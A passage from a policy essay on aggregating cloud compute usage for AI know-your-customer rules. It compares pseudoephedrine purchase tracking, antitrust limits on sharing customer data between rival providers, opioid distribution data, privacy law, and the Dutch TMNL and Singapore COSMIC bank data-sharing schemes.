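Blocking sales had another drawback for the police. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that allowed sales over the limit and recorded the buyers. Officers could use the illegal purchase to get a search warrant. Once NPLEx began blocking those sales, the same people stayed within the limit and became harder to find. Police could still ask to be alerted when a known suspect bought the medicine. One such alert led a Tennessee task force to a man who was selling it to a producer in Mississippi. Equifax now advertises automated tools in NPLEx for finding groups of people who buy together.

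The number of blocks is also a poor measure of success. Pharmacies in Western Australia refused fewer sales after the state made real-time recording mandatory. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* suggests that illicit buyers may have stayed away for fear of being caught, or that customers may have switched to other medicines. Smurfing would produce the same decline, since recruits who stay within the limit are never refused.

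### Which lessons apply to compute

The volume of data shouldn't be a problem for a compute regulator. It might receive a few hundred or a few thousand reports a year, whereas NPLEx handled more than 19 million attempted purchases in seven months.

A developer would also have a much harder time finding 50 independent companies to rent chips on its behalf than a drug producer would have finding 50 people to buy cold medicine. Someone with an ID and a few dollars can buy a box, but renting 500 H100s for 90 days costs $3.24 million at $3 per chip-hour, and the provider will want to know that the customer can pay.

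A customer that wanted 1,500 H100s could, however, set up two shell companies itself and rent 750 through each, which would keep both below 12 million TPP. The regulator could link them if it knew who owned them. But if providers ask about owners only during full checks, they will never ask these two companies, because neither is large enough to need one. Providers should therefore collect the names of the parent company and main owners from every customer above the reporting floor. This is more work than a light check, but without it the regulator would only have a total for each name, as NPLEx does.

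Splitting compute can also make it less useful, whereas pseudoephedrine bought by 50 people works as well as the same amount bought by one. Chips spread across ten providers are poorly suited to training one large model. Customers who run finished models or small experiments lose much less by splitting, so they could copy the smurfs' method more successfully.

A cloud provider can switch off a customer's access at any time, so a regulator that discovers after a month that a customer has passed the threshold can still require full checks and stop the rental if the customer fails them. NPLEx, by contrast, has to respond before a sale because the pharmacy can't take the medicine back afterwards. For compute, real-time reports are worth requiring mainly when a customer could do serious harm within a few weeks.

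The experience in Indiana and Tennessee is a reason to avoid automatic refusals. Passing a compute threshold usually isn't an offense, and the rule in the example only requires full checks. A customer who is refused may return as two smaller ones. If the provider instead rents out the chips and carries out the checks, the regulator keeps a record of a large customer and learns who owns it.

Compute thresholds can also go out of date, as the limits on pseudoephedrine did. Part of the rise in methamphetamine laboratories after 2007 came from a new method that needed only a plastic bottle and less pseudoephedrine, so people could make their own methamphetamine from smaller purchases. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, which is why Egan and Heim want regular reviews of the threshold. When a regulator lowers the threshold, it has to lower the reporting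 floor too. If T fell from 10^25 to 2 × 10^24 operations and the floor stayed at 10^24, a customer could pass the new threshold by using just under 10^24 operations at each of three providers, and none of them would have to report it.

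## Keeping rival providers from learning each other's business

To put a customer in the right due diligence tier, the regulator has to tell each provider something about what the customer rents elsewhere. The providers compete, so they could also use that information in their own sales. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other directly, but it protects customers much less when rivals learn the information from a regulator.

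### What a total reveals about a customer

Suppose a customer pays Provider A $3.24 million to rent 500 H100s for 90 days, and the contract is about to expire. If Provider A finds out that the customer's total across all providers is also 500, it knows it is the only supplier. Moving to another cloud takes time and money, so Provider A could ask for an extra $324,000, or 10%, with a good chance that the customer will pay.

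If the total is 1,500, Provider A knows that the customer has other suppliers and could leave more easily. It might offer a discount or bid to supply the other 1,000 chips, so revealing the total can also lower the price. But a customer can already show Provider A a rival's offer if it expects to benefit, or keep quiet if it has no other supplier. The customer loses that choice if the regulator reveals the total.

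A series of totals is more revealing. A startup that goes from 1,500 chips to 6,000 in one quarter may be about to train a much larger model. Totals for many customers can also reveal a rival's spare capacity. If Provider B owns 10,000 chips and the customers it shares with Provider A give up 3,000 of them, Provider A can guess that Provider B has idle machines and will soon lower its prices to fill them. Provider A could then sign its own customers to longer contracts before Provider B lowers its prices.

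Knowing a customer's total compute is especially useful to cloud companies because they often negotiate prices customer by customer. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes private discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, along with credits for free use.

### Providers that invest in their customers or compete with them

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market. Ramzanali points out that their parent companies can supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the same cloud customer. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. They also rent it compute and develop their own AI models. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced in November 2025 that it would invest in Anthropic too.

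If a regulator gave Anthropic's compute total to Google, Google would learn something about the sales of its cloud rivals, Amazon and Microsoft. It would also learn how much compute a rival AI developer has. Some of this information already leaks through investments. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, warned in 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information.

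Anthropic announces many of its contracts, so its total would reveal less than the total of a startup that keeps its purchases secret. If the startup is building a product that competes with Google's, it may not want Google to know it has just tripled its compute at Amazon.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge the antitrust concerns but expect their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because the rules would cover only workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning doesn't apply to a reporting floor of 100 H100s, which a customer could rent for 90 days for about $650,000.

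### How US courts treat exchanges between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An exchange of information can be evidence that companies secretly agreed on prices. The exchange can also be illegal by itself if the companies agreed to it and it harms competition.

The Supreme Court ruled against such an exchange in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969). Cardboard box makers in the southeastern US, who controlled about 90% of the market, gave each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. Although they hadn't agreed to charge the same prices, the Court found that the exchanges kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have.

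In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanges of price data don't always harm competition and can make markets more competitive. Courts therefore judge these exchanges under the rule of reason, which requires them to look at the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows that companies can't avoid antitrust law by sharing data through a consultant. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies were accused of exchanging salary data through outside consultants and using it to hold down pay. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead. It considered how recent and specific the data was, and the fact that employees couldn't see it.

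A voluntary exchange of customer totals between cloud companies would have several of the features that worried these courts. A few companies dominate the market, and the figures would be current, specific to one customer and hidden from the public. In the providers' favor, they would be sharing quantities rather than prices, and they could say they were doing it for safety.

The safety argument may not help providers much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Providers would have a better argument if they could show that their exchange barely affected competition.

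AI developers have recently asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and exemptions. Permission to share customer totals would be a much smaller request, but it would come from some of the same companies.

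For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about safety agreements between AI companies. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Cloud companies could ask for one before trying a voluntary exchange.

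### The guidance that the agencies withdrew

Until 2023, companies had fairly clear federal guidance on which information exchanges the agencies would normally not challenge. The guidance was written for healthcare, but other industries also relied on it. An exchange qualified if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each published statistic combined data from at least five contributors, none with more than 25% of the total.

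The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew this guidance in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on possible new guidance by April 24, 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they were still working on it in July, and they do not appear to have published a replacement since.

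For now, companies have to take what guidance they can from a settlement in the meat industry. The Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, which collected data from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports comparing their prices, costs and output. Agri Stats agreed to settle in May 2026, subject to court approval, without admitting wrongdoing.

Processors could use the reports to predict each other's plans, even though the reports left out some names. According to the complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the head of one chicken company told investors in 2009 that he saw no reason to increase production, because Agri Stats data showed that his competitors wouldn't increase theirs.

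According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the government's economic expert estimated that, adjusted for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports. The expert also estimated that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices the reports showed were low as to cut those shown to be high. These figures come from one side of a case that never reached a verdict. Agri Stats had argued that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026).

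The Justice Department says an exchange of information is riskier when the information is commercially sensitive, detailed, recent or reliable. It also says an exchange can give sellers an advantage in negotiations if buyers can't see the same data. A regulator that sent providers a customer's exact total every month would create all of these problems. The figure would be more reliable than most because it would come from bills.

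Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) describes the limits in the settlement. Each statistic in the reports generally has to include data from at least three contributors, none supplying more than 70% of it. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for some data about production decisions. These limits are looser than those in the old healthcare guidance, but they apply to only one company, and meeting them doesn't guarantee anyone else immunity. The Justice Department has argued in other cases that combining data doesn't by itself make an exchange legal.

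### Information exchange in EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. If a company tells a competitor its plans and the competitor takes them into account, the two may have engaged in an illegal concerted practice, even without an agreement.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, treat prices, customer data, quantities and capacity as potentially sensitive. Passing data through a third party doesn't make the exchange lawful. The guidelines suggest precautions, such as combining figures so that nobody can recognize an individual company, or giving the data to a "clean team" of employees who don't work on sales.

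In July 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an exchange of information between Portuguese banks in the *Banco BPN* case. The banks had told each other the interest margins they planned to charge, and each month they shared how much they had lent. Portugal's competition authority had accused them only of this exchange, not of fixing prices. The Court held that such an exchange could restrict competition "by object", which means an authority doesn't have to prove that customers paid more.

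A provider's compute figures are more like the banks' lending volumes than the banks' margins. But the Court's conclusion depended at least on the margins the banks planned to charge, so the ruling doesn't establish that sharing past volumes alone would be illegal by object. An authority could still try to show that such an exchange had harmful effects. Providers would be particularly unwise to tell each other their customers' *planned* use, which the attestations suggested earlier include.

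### What a legal duty to report changes

Providers that report to a regulator because the law requires it haven't made an agreement with each other, and their reports go to the government rather than to their competitors. This is the main legal advantage of central aggregation over direct data exchange between providers.

The advantage covers only what the law requires. The companies in the *Gypsum* case phoned each other to check the prices offered to particular customers. They argued they were trying to comply with a law on price discrimination, which let a seller give one customer a lower price if it believed in good faith that it was matching a competitor's offer. The Supreme Court replied that a seller could act in good faith without calling the competitor. Similarly, a compute rule that requires providers to report to a regulator wouldn't excuse Provider A for phoning Provider B to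 compare figures before filing.

Under the EU guidelines, companies that are legally required to share data should also share no more than the law requires. If a law leaves companies no choice at all, Article 101 generally doesn't apply to what that law makes them do. But EU countries may not pass laws that require or encourage companies to break Article 101.

A legal duty also takes away some of the customer's protection. Suppose the regulator sends the customer's total to Providers A and B, and each separately decides to charge more. The customer may have nobody to sue, because the providers never agreed to anything and the regulator was following the law. The compute rule therefore has to limit what the regulator may send and what providers may do with it. For example, it could prohibit providers from using the information for anything except customer checks and fine them for passing it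 to their sales departments.

### Working out a rival's share by subtraction

A provider knows how much it rents to a customer, so a total also tells it how much the customer rents elsewhere:

*use elsewhere = total − own share*

If the customer has two providers, each can calculate the other's exact share. If it has three, each learns what the other two supply together.

Sending only the tier hides much more, but not everything. It takes 758 H100s to reach the invented threshold of 12 million TPP. If Provider A supplies 500 H100s and learns that the customer is above the threshold, it can infer that the customer has at least 258 elsewhere.

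| What the regulator sends Provider A | What Provider A learns about the 1,000 chips rented elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The total, 1,500 chips | There are exactly 1,000 |
| A band, 1,001 to 2,000 chips | There are between 501 and 1,500 |
| "Above the threshold" | There are at least 258 |
| Nothing | Nothing |

Provider A would also learn from a "below the threshold" result that the customer has at most 257 chips elsewhere. If Provider A alone supplies 758 chips or more, it already knows that the customer is above the threshold, so it learns nothing from the tier.

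A provider can learn much more if it sees when the tier changes. Suppose a customer has 300 H100s at Provider B and 400 at Provider A. The total of 700 is below the threshold, so Provider A knows that the customer has at most 357 chips elsewhere. The customer then rents another 100 from Provider A and moves into the higher tier. Provider A now knows that the customer has at least 258 chips elsewhere. If nothing changed at Provider B in the meantime, the number is between 258 and 357. If the customer had added one chip at a time, Provider A could have worked out that it was exactly 300.

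The limits in the Agri Stats settlement wouldn't prevent this kind of calculation. Suppose a customer rents 700 chips from Provider A, 200 from B and 100 from C. There are three contributors and the largest supplies exactly 70% of the chips, so publishing the total of 1,000 would satisfy both limits. But Provider B can subtract its own 200 and guess that Provider A supplies about 800, which is 14% too high.

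Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish totals for industries with few companies. Some use the p-percent rule, under which they withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. With p set at 15, the agency would withhold the total in this example. A compute regulator could apply the same test before sending a total, but would often have to withhold it, since many customers have only two or three providers. Cryptography can calculate a total without anyone seeing the separate figures, but a provider that receives the total can still subtract its own share.

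### What drug distributors can see about a pharmacy

US drug distributors have faced a similar problem with opioids. They have to know their customers and report suspicious orders, but a pharmacy can buy from several distributors, and each sees only its own sales. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) already had the combined figures in its Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS), which tracks controlled drugs from the manufacturer to the pharmacy or hospital. But the DEA left each distributor to look for suspicious patterns by itself, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Regulation enables better coordination of where opioids are going*.

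In February 2018, the DEA began letting distributors look up how many others had supplied a prospective customer in the previous six months. LexBlog's *DEA gives wholesalers access to some ARCOS data but not quantities purchased* (2018) said this was of little or no use, because distributors wanted to know how much the customer had bought. A pharmacy might buy a few pills from each of four distributors, or an enormous number from one. For the same reason, telling a cloud company only how many other providers a customer has wouldn't help it choose a tier.

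Congress addressed this in October 2018 with the SUPPORT Act, which requires the DEA to tell manufacturers and distributors the total quantity of opioids each pharmacy receives and how many distributors supply it. DEA (2019) announced that more than 1,500 manufacturers and distributors could now see the amounts. It gave the example of a distributor that might question a new pharmacy customer after seeing that the pharmacy had recently bought unusual quantities from many suppliers.

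It isn't entirely clear how detailed these figures are. The 2019 announcement says users can see the anonymized amount that "each distributor" sold. A later DEA presentation, *ARCOS and SORs VDAT*, says the results show the number of suppliers and the amounts ordered, which could mean just a total. If a pharmacy has two suppliers, the difference doesn't matter, because each can work out the other's amount by subtracting its own from the total or by recognizing its own in the list. With three or more suppliers, a list reveals each one's amount without its name, and a distributor that knows the local market might guess whose it is.

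According to Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*, the settlement bars Agri Stats from using markers that reveal how many companies contributed to a figure. ARCOS, by contrast, shows that number to every distributor that looks up a pharmacy, even if the number is one. This is lawful because Congress decided that distributors needed the information to keep drugs from reaching the illegal market.

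The Act also makes distributors responsible for reviewing the data. When the government decides whether to act against a distributor for failing to prevent illegal sales, it may consider that the data was available. The distributor can no longer say it had no way of knowing about a pharmacy's other suppliers. A cloud company that received a customer's tier would be in a similar position.

There is much less evidence about whether the tool works. The distributors' trade association welcomed it as closing a gap in their information, according to Chain Drug Review. The DEA was still presenting it to the industry in November 2025, at a seminar that was to cover its effectiveness in helping distributors check customers, according to NCPA's *Register for DEA’s free ARCOS virtual seminar* (2025). Neither source gives the number of lookups, refused orders or suspicious pharmacies found. Opioid prescribing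 was also already falling before 2018, so a later drop in shipments wouldn't show that the tool worked.

A compute regulator should be more cautious with totals than the DEA is, because a developer's chip purchases may reveal that a new model is coming, while a pharmacy's painkiller purchases reveal little about its future products. According to the DEA's presentation, distributors can't look up manufacturers or other distributors. A compute regulator should copy that restriction. Otherwise, Provider A could look up a reseller that rents chips from Provider B and learn how large a competitor's business is.

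It could also let providers look up a customer only when the customer has asked to rent from them and given permission, as many people do when a landlord wants to see their credit report. A customer that refused permission would get the full checks.

### Which safeguards work for compute

An independent body could run the system instead of the providers, but independence isn't enough. Agri Stats was an outside company that meat processors trusted to collect and check their data, and the Justice Department argued that this trust made the exchange of data more harmful. The body counting compute should therefore earn nothing from giving providers information, and the law should limit what it sends them.

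Another common safeguard is to delay sharing the data, but this works poorly when contracts are long. The Justice Department notes that even data several months old can describe the current market if companies renew contracts only every six months or every year. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs through May 2029, so a total from last quarter may still be almost correct. Delay protects customers better if they rent by the hour and their use changes quickly. The regulator needs recent data to act in time, so any delay should apply only to what it sends back to providers.

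Telling providers a customer's tier reveals less than telling them its exact total, but each extra tier adds a boundary from which they can calculate the customer's use elsewhere. Two tiers therefore protect confidentiality better than five. The regulator could also update tiers on fixed dates, so that a provider can't easily tell which purchase caused a change. It could keep a customer in the higher tier for at least a year, even if the customer gave up some chips. This would cause some unnecessary checks, but the provider wouldn't learn when the customer had reduced its use elsewhere.

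The regulator could make a customer's tier even harder to infer by ordering full checks on some randomly chosen customers below the threshold. Suppose providers report 100 customers, of whom 20 are above it. If the regulator adds a random 10% of the other 80, it orders 28 full checks instead of 20. A provider that receives one of these orders, and knows nothing else about the customer, can then be only 71% sure that the customer is above the threshold. The regulator would have to keep the same random customers for some time, because if it chose new ones every quarter, providers could identify the customers who always needed full checks.

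Providers could also keep the information from their sales staff. A separate compliance team would receive the tier and do the checks, much like the EU's clean teams. This would cost little at Amazon or Google, which have large compliance departments, but at a small cloud company the same person may sell chips and check customers. Even at a large company, the sales team will probably notice when a customer has to name all its owners. Providers also need to keep the information from staff who manage investments in AI developers or build competing models.

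A better solution for most customers is for the regulator or an independent body to carry out the full checks. Provider A would report 500 chips and hear back only if the customer failed, in which case the regulator would tell it to stop renting to that customer. If the customer passed, Provider A would learn nothing about the customer's use of other providers. The customer would also have to explain its ownership only once, instead of showing the same documents to several companies that might compete with it.

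Having one provider check the customer for all the others would be cheaper, but that provider would learn that the customer had other suppliers, and the others might learn which provider had done the check. Having the regulator do the checks avoids this, though it would need enough staff to do them quickly. That seems feasible with a few hundred customers a year, but with several thousand the regulator might have to leave the clearest cases to the providers.

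When a customer exceeds the threshold at a single provider, that provider can carry out the full checks without hearing from the regulator. The regulator would then check only customers who are below the threshold at every provider but above it in total, such as the customer with 500 chips at each of three providers.

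## Protecting customers' data, in law and by cryptography

If the regulator carries out the full checks itself, rival providers learn less about a customer, but the regulator learns more. It would hold a record of what the customer rents, from whom and for how long, along with the names of the customer's owners. Whether a provider may hand over this information depends on the kind of data, who receives it and which country's law applies. Cryptography can reduce how much of it anyone needs to see.

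### Personal data and commercial secrets

Privacy law protects people, and most large compute customers are companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. It usually doesn't cover a record that a company rented 500 H100s from March to May, because the record isn't about a person. The same record would be personal data if a researcher had rented the chips in their own name.

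The company may still want to keep its compute use secret. US and EU law broadly define a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A plan to triple the company's compute next quarter could meet that definition, but a contract it has announced in a press release couldn't.

| What a provider might report | Personal data? | Commercial secret? |
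|---|---|---|
| Chip model, quantity and dates for a company | Usually not | Often |
| The same details for an individual customer | Yes | Sometimes |
| Names of directors and owners | Yes | Sometimes |
| Network addresses used to log in | Often | Rarely |

A regulator that only wants a total can do without the login addresses, but it needs the owners' details to link a group's subsidiaries. Even a register that lists only companies will therefore contain some personal data.

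The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a customer's competitors, request federal records. The act exempts confidential commercial information, but a compute rule should state that the exemption covers providers' reports, so that the regulator doesn't have to argue the point at every request.

### What US law lets a provider hand over

The main US law on what cloud companies may disclose is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It applies to businesses that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, and renting out AI chips seems to fit that description. The Act gives the strongest protection to the contents of a customer's communications. A regulator needs billing records, not contents, to calculate a customer's total compute, and the Act's rules on disclosing those records depend on who receives them.

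This Act lets a provider give billing records to any private company, even a competitor. The provider may not volunteer them to a federal, state or local agency unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or an emergency that puts someone's life at risk. The Act would therefore let Provider A tell Provider B how many chips a customer rents, but not offer the same figure to the Commerce Department. Competition law is much more likely to restrict the exchange between rivals than the disclosure to the government.

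The government can force a provider to hand over records. A subpoena is enough for basic facts such as the customer's name, type of service and means of payment. For more detailed records, investigators generally need a warrant or a court order, and to get the order they must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. These powers are suited to investigating one customer at a time, so they would be a poor basis for monthly reports on hundreds of customers whom nobody suspects of a crime.

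A voluntary scheme in which US providers report to a regulator could therefore break the law whenever a customer hasn't consented. Providers could ask for consent in their contracts, but customers with something to hide could refuse and rent from a provider that didn't ask. Congress could solve this by requiring the reports and adding an exception to the Act. A regulation alone would be riskier, because an agency can't normally override a statute.

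The 2024 BIS proposal had a related weakness in its legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that gives the president broad emergency powers and also supports US sanctions. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, thought the proposal might revive questions about how far those powers extend.

### What the GDPR and cloud contracts add

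Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis to share personal data. An EU or national law requiring providers to report their customers' owners would supply one. Without such a law, a provider would probably have to claim a "legitimate interest" and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. An owner who never expected a cloud company to put their name in a shared register could reasonably complain. Providers could also rely on consent, but people can withdraw it at any time, which would leave gaps in the register.

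The GDPR also restricts using personal data for a purpose that doesn't fit the one it was collected for. According to Heim and colleagues, providers usually collect data for billing, marketing, service analysis, optimization and legal obligations. Assessing whether a customer is a danger to the public is a different purpose from billing, so a provider can't assume that it may reuse the data.

Contracts protect much of the company data that the GDPR leaves out. Cloud contracts commonly promise confidentiality but allow disclosures that the law requires. A provider could therefore file a compulsory report, but the customer might sue if the provider sent the same figures to a voluntary scheme. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, so a provider might have to check hundreds of different clauses. The provider could write permission to report into new contracts, but a customer with two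 years left on an old one would not have to accept the change.

### When the report goes to another country's government

A foreign customer may object more to the government that receives the report than to the report itself. Allison and Triolo write that reports under the 2024 proposal would have included the customer's cybersecurity practices and any past breaches, which is far more than a regulator needs to add up a customer's compute. Cloud companies would probably have had to ask customers for these details. The US government could also have used "special measures" to make a provider close a customer's account.

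A group of French AI experts told President Macron that the American plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets. They also warned that the plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development in other countries. Allison and Triolo compare the proposal to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law on access to data held on servers abroad, which caused a political backlash in France.

European law may also restrict what providers can report to foreign governments. The GDPR lets a provider meet a foreign agency's demand for personal data only if the demand is based on an international agreement or the provider has another legal ground for the transfer. For other data held in the EU, such as the number of chips a company rents, the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. US law could therefore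 require an American provider to report data from its Paris data center that EU or French law restricts it from sharing.

Suppose a French startup rents 500 H100s each from an American, a French and a Singaporean provider. If each government collects reports only from its own country's providers, each sees 7.9 million TPP and none knows that the startup is above 12 million. To find this out, one government has to receive the others' figures.

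Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own national governments, which would share selected information under agreed criteria. American cloud companies could confirm that a developer had made its report without routinely sending the details to Washington. In the startup's case, the French regulator would calculate the total and tell the other two governments only that it was above the threshold. The startup and France would probably both prefer this arrangement. It doesn't settle how to handle customers from countries outside the agreement, a problem that Allison and Triolo acknowledge, particularly for China.

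### The objection to KYC duties

Some critics would prefer that nobody collected the data. In 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that the assumptions behind KYC duties for AI fail in most of the settings where governments might impose those duties. Its example is an AI developer that has to question business customers about their cybersecurity work. These customers use AI models rather than rent chips, but much of the argument also applies to compute.

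According to the Cato Institute, US bank reporting cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, the IRS, or roughly 100,000 reports per investigation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because other agencies use the reports too. Still, Congress itself tried to reduce the burden in 1994, 2001 and 2020, and the Cato Institute considers those attempts failures.

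A collection of AI logs from thousands of customers, which would exist only because the law required it, could show an attacker what each company is working on and where it is weak. US banks have to keep their records for five years, and the Cato Institute expects pressure to keep AI logs for as long. A compute register would contain less than those logs, but it would still show which companies were about to expand.

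The Cato Institute also thinks that KYC duties catch honest people more reliably than criminals. Honest firms answer truthfully, while criminals split their work across accounts or providers, or run freely available models on their own hardware. Cato expects startups to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which could protect the largest AI companies from competition. Cato would first test other remedies, such as higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practices.

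Parts of this argument are weaker for a count of chips. The Cato Institute points out that nobody can draw a clear line around "cyber-related activity", and that a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang might type the same request. But a provider can tell whether a customer has 758 H100s without guessing what they are for. The point about splitting is a reason to calculate totals from providers' bills, though it still holds for customers who own their chips. The danger of a breach is almost the same for compute data.

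Heim and colleagues respond to worries about the burden by proposing to cover only the small set of customers building the most advanced systems, whose billing data the providers already hold. The Cato Institute accepts KYC checks in a similar case, when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

This reply works well for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but less well for one of 12 million TPP, which a well-funded startup could reach for about $4.9 million over 90 days, at $3 per chip-hour. Even a short list has a drawback, because the few companies on it are the ones whose plans rivals and foreign spies most want to know.

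### Five Dutch banks that pooled their payment data

Banks have the same difficulty as cloud companies. Suppose firm A pays firm B through one bank, B pays firm C through a second, and C sends the money back to A through a third. Each payment looks ordinary, and only someone with all three banks' records can see that the money has gone in a circle.

In 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to find patterns like this. The five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. They gave TMNL pseudonymized data, with codes in place of names, on business customers only. Tweakers' *Nederlandse banken stoppen met collectieve transactiemonitoring* reports that these customers had annual sales of up to €250 million, and that the plan was eventually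 to monitor all payments of €100 or more.

Each bank also continued to monitor its own customers. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) points out that TMNL had to disclose enough to make pooling the data useful, but not so much that it caused privacy problems.

The pooling itself caused the most opposition. The Dutch data protection authority called the national approach a "banking dragnet", and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had concerns too, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024). A Dutch bill proposed to let banks pool data on almost everyone. The EU, meanwhile, was preparing an anti-money-laundering regulation with narrower limits. The Dutch government's *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket* compares them:

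| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pool data | Banks in the Netherlands | Any EU business with anti-money-laundering duties |
| Whose data | All customers, except private individuals' payments under €100 | Higher-risk customers, and those who need a closer look to decide whether they are higher-risk |
| Approval in advance | No formal role for supervisors | Supervisors verify the safeguards, with the privacy authority where appropriate |
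| Use of the results | Each bank must make its own judgment | Each bank must make its own judgment and can't rely on the pooled data alone |

The EU regulation covers fewer people but lets members share more information about each, including details of a customer's owners and, with permission from the national financial intelligence unit, suspicious transactions.

In July 2024 the banks decided that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and began to close TMNL (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). About 60 people worked there. The regulation doesn't apply until July 2027, and the banks acted without waiting for a court to rule against them. Birgit Snijder-Kuipers, a law professor interviewed by PONT Data&Privacy, had said a few months earlier that the new rules would still permit some cooperation. She described the decision as a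 political choice between detecting more crime and protecting more privacy.

There appears to be no public count of the laundering cases that TMNL found and the banks would have missed on their own, so the effect of its closure is hard to judge. The Netherlands is still pursuing data sharing. A December 2025 letter from the Dutch government to parliament describes a European pilot in which banks and financial intelligence units exchange information about specific cases under existing law. Supervisors are writing guidance on what the new regulation will allow, and privacy authorities are preparing their own interpretation. The ministers want the two to agree eventually.

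Pseudonymization didn't save TMNL, because the EU's limits cover whose data is pooled as well as who can read it. A compute regulator that replaced customers' names with codes could face the same objection if it collected records on everyone.

### Singapore's narrower scheme

Singapore began with tighter limits. On April 1, 2024, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched COSMIC, a platform it had developed with six large banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows certain objectively defined warning signs, or "red flags" (The Asian Banker, 2024). The platform's initial targets are the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial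 crime* (2026).

Parliament amended the Financial Services and Markets Act in May 2023 to give the banks a legal basis for sharing information, and the new provisions took effect the day COSMIC opened, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. The banks must also have safeguards to keep the shared information confidential.

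A bank can use COSMIC to ask another bank about a customer, send information without being asked, or put a customer on a watchlist that alerts the others. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* adds that MAS gives the banks the red flags and thresholds privately so that criminals can't plan around them.

MAS says the shared information has led banks to file more reports of suspicious transactions and close a significant number of suspicious accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore, but the article gives no figures. A closed account isn't necessarily a success, because the customer may have been innocent. MAS plans to add more banks and other kinds of financial crime, and recognizes the risk that banks will drop customers without good reason. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) dates the news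 to August 2026 and says the expansion will take two years.

COSMIC, like any scheme triggered by suspicion, would miss a compute customer that splits its use into ordinary-looking orders. TMNL's design would find that customer, but only by collecting data on many others. The EU regulation's second group, customers who need a closer look before anyone can tell how risky they are, suggests a compromise. A customer above the reporting floor fits that description fairly well, because the regulator doesn't suspect it of anything but has an objective reason to find out its total compute use.

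A compute regulator could also copy Singapore's secrecy by telling providers the reporting floor without publishing it. If customers know that the floor is 100 H100s, someone can hide 1,500 chips by renting at most 90 from each of 17 providers. If they know only that the floor is between 50 and 150, a cautious customer would have to rent fewer than 50 from each provider and find 31 providers. The secret might not last, though, because dozens of providers would know it and some of them rent chips from each other.

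### Adding numbers without revealing them

Both bank schemes let somebody read the shared records. In a May 2025 letter in the Dutch government's *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2025), ministers supported privacy-enhancing technology, which could let banks use each other's information without processing personal data. They thought general lists of refused customers would be disproportionate.

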